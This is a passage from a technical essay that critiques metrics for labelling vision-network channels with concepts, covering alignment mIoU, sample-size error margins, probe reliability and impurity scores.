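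The best of the five labelling methods they compared this way had an average correlation of 0.19. A correlation of that size means the label accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rater error may partly explain the low correlation, since raters were wrong about 13% of the time in a trial with clear concepts. But the result also fits the earlier finding that people who recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly struggle to predict its moderate responses.

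Oikarinen and colleagues left Network Dissection out of the human study after a preliminary comparison that used a vision-language model in place of raters. In that comparison, its labels had an average correlation of 0.12 for ResNet-50 and 0.03 for the transformer. They think the correlations were low mainly because Broden lacks concepts such as animal species, which these units often respond to. The transformer units also have no activation maps, so the method couldn't use location for them.

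### Alignment mIoU under the same checks

The calculation in this subsection doesn't come from any of the papers. It uses the formula for a channel's contribution to the AUiC, $2m-1$, where $m$ is the channel's alignment mIoU with its best-matching concept. Suppose a concept covers 5% of all pixels and a channel's mask matches it perfectly.

| Case | Overlap | Union | Plain IoU | $2m-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
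| Correct labels | 5% | 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the labels deleted | 2.5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Labels doubled | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

If a concept covers a share $p$ of the pixels, the contribution falls to $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{p}{2-p}$ when half the labels disappear and to $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{p}{1-p}$ when they double. A perfect channel therefore loses at least half of its score, however rare the concept is, so alignment mIoU passes both checks in the idealised case.

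It passes because it includes plain IoU. The background term that Losch and colleagues added would fail by itself, for the same reason that accuracy fails. If a concept covers 0.1% of the pixels, deleting half of its labels lowers the background term only from 1 to 0.9995.

A more serious weakness appears when the labels are correct but the channel responds to two unrelated concepts. Suppose a channel fires equally on wheels and on foliage, each covering 5% of the pixels. For the label "wheel", the overlap is 5% and the union is 10%, the same as when the labels double, so the channel contributes 0.45. If it also responded equally to a third unrelated concept of the same size, it would still contribute 0.23.

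So a layer in which every channel mixed two unrelated concepts could have an AUiC of 0.45, while ordinary street-scene layers scored 0.1 or less and SSBs reached "over 0.3" on Cityscapes-Parts. An SSB score of 0.3 could come from channels that each match one concept loosely, or from channels that each match about three small concepts precisely, which would be much harder to interpret.

The late USBs' score of 0.6 on Cityscapes-Classes is stronger evidence. For the average to reach 0.6, at least a fifth of the channels must each contribute more than 0.5. Such a channel must have a plain IoU above 0.5, which means that over half of its mask lies on a single concept.

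Switching to correlation wouldn't solve the problem, since the wheel-and-foliage channel has a correlation of 0.69 with "wheel". Reporting the share of each channel's mask that its best concept covers would help. That share would be 50% for the wheel-and-foliage channel, and close to 100% for a channel that detects half of the wheels and nothing else.

### How many examples a score needs

Even a good score can be wrong if it comes from too few examples. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived margins of error for several scores. With $|C|$ candidate concepts, the measured IoU is within

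$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value for all of them at once, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of independent examples in which the unit is active or the concept is present. Examples with neither don't count, so a large dataset helps little if the concept is rare.

For the 40 concepts of Cityscapes-Parts and a probability of 95%, the margin is 0.06 with 1,000 such examples, 0.19 with 100 and 0.61 with 10. The dataset has millions of pixels, but neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so the effective number of examples is probably closer to the number of separate objects, which is small for the rarest concepts. These margins are worst-case guarantees and typical errors should be smaller, but a single channel's score for a rare concept in this set still deserves little trust.

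Searching over thresholds, as the AUiC does, raises the margin only modestly. Trying 20 thresholds for each of 40 concepts is like having 800 candidates instead of 40, which raises the margin for 100 examples from 0.19 to 0.23.

The paper also suggests resampling the images many times to check whether a unit keeps its label. Network Dissection's labels were more stable under this test than those of a method that matches whole images with text, possibly because Network Dissection uses the concept's location.

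### Accurate detectors of the wrong thing

An SSB's channels are trained as linear concept detectors, so their names are only as reliable as those detectors. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) showed that a detector can be accurate without having learned its concept. The study used a late layer of ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden.

For "horse", they trained an ordinary detector on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then trained a second detector to distinguish 50 images that the first had wrongly labelled "horse" from other images without horses, so none of its training images contained a horse. Averaged over all 148 concepts, detectors trained the second way still recognised the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary detectors and 50% for guessing.

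The researchers conclude that ordinary detectors rely heavily on things that often appear with the concept, such as pasture. They also note that the two detectors have similar weights. But the second detector learns from the first one's mistakes, so it partly copies whatever the first one responds to. If those mistakes were mostly cows and zebras, the second detector could have learned to detect four-legged bodies rather than pasture. The experiment still shows that a detector can reach 74% accuracy without any examples of the concept, which is reason enough not to rely on accuracy.

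More direct evidence comes from a measure called hard accuracy, which is the accuracy after replacing each test image's background with a random image that lacks the concept. A second measure, the segmentation score, is the share of a detector's positive evidence that lies on the labelled object. The table compares detectors trained on whole-image labels with detectors trained on pixel masks. "Shared weights" means a detector uses the same weights at every location.

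| Detector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Image labels, shared weights | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Pixel masks | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Pixel masks, shared weights | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

The detectors trained on image labels do little better than guessing once the background is removed. Some of this drop may occur because the edited images look unnatural, but that can't explain why the detectors with the highest ordinary accuracy aren't the best on hard accuracy.

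Their third measure, robustness, measures how stable a detector's output is when the image is flipped, turned grey or made noisy. It is less useful, because nearly any direction in a large layer is almost at right angles to a given change. All the detectors scored above 0.9 out of 1, but a random direction in a layer with 100,000 numbers would score about 0.997 without detecting anything.

These results mostly favour SSBs, whose detectors use pixel labels and share weights across locations. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that this combination gave the highest hard accuracy. However, they trained their mask detectors on every location in an image, including those without the concept, while an SSB's part detectors are trained only on locations with a labelled part.

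The mask detectors also tended to learn textures. For "car", they responded to shiny metal, while detectors trained on image labels responded more to wheels and road. A "car door" channel that had learned shiny metal would overlap well with doors in most street scenes but would also respond to a metal shutter. Replacing the background behind labelled parts would be a simple way to test an SSB for such mistakes, using only the existing masks as labels.

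### Scoring a whole set of channels

Testing each channel against its own concept leaves out what it reveals about the others. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, proposed two scores for this kind of leakage. The first, the oracle impurity score, trains a small network to predict each concept $j$ from each channel $i$ and records the AUC in a table $\hat{\pi}$. A second table, $\pi$, holds the AUCs for predicting each concept from the true labels of the others. With $k$ concepts, the score is

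$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(\hat{\pi}_{ij} - \pi_{ij}\right)^2}$$

Suppose the true labels of "wheel" and "window" are unrelated, so each predicts the other with an AUC of 0.5. If the wheel channel predicts windows with an AUC of 0.8 and the window channel predicts wheels with 0.6, the differences from the true labels are 0.3 and 0.1. If both channels also predict their own concept perfectly, the score is 0.32. If wheels and windows usually occurred together and the true labels gave 0.8, the wheel channel's 0.8 would not count as impurity.

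To test the score, the researchers built two artificial sets of five channels. In both, a channel's value was above 0.95 when its concept was present and below 0.05 when it was absent. In the impure set, the exact value within each range also encoded the other four concepts. The oracle score was 0.05 for the pure set and 0.23 for the impure one, while several older measures of how well a representation separates its factors hardly differed between the two sets.

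But 0.23 is far too low. Each impure channel contains enough information to predict all five concepts perfectly. Given the correlations built into the data, the score would be about 0.75 if the small network had decoded all of that information, so it must have missed most of the hidden code. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) similarly argues that impurity scores have limited resolution because they depend on prediction performance instead of measuring information directly. A low impurity score is therefore weak evidence that a channel is pure.

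The second score, the niche impurity score, detects information spread over several channels. For each concept, it removes the channels that correlate with it beyond some cut-off, predicts the concept from the rest, and averages the AUC over concepts and cut-offs. The pure set scored 0.66 and the impure set 0.72. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which still uses both scores, describes 0.5 as the value for no impurity. This value can't be right for correlated concepts, because pure channels for windows and doors will help to predict wheels if the three often occur together. The niche score doesn't subtract the AUC that the true labels would achieve, so it should only be used to compare models on the same data.

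Despite these limits, the scores showed differences that accuracy missed. Two concept bottleneck models had similar concept and class accuracy, but one passed raw concept scores to its class predictor and the other passed probabilities between 0 and 1. The raw-score model was more impure, and correcting its concepts made its class predictions worse, while the same correction improved the other model's predictions. Training with concept labels didn't guarantee purity. *Concept whitening*, which uses labelled examples to align a layer's channels with concepts, was at least as impure by the oracle score as some methods trained without concept labels. It was more impure when the researchers kept its full activation maps than when they reduced each map to one number.

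An SSB passes on both raw scores and full maps, so these results suggest that its channels may be quite impure. Like the AUiC, correlation wouldn't reveal this. For example, a channel that outputs 5 on car wheels, 7 on equally common bus wheels and 0 elsewhere has a correlation of about 0.99 with "wheel". The oracle score could detect the difference because the SSB's list separates the two kinds of wheel. But it would miss anything the channels encode that isn't on the list, such as whether a wheel belongs to a parked or a moving car.
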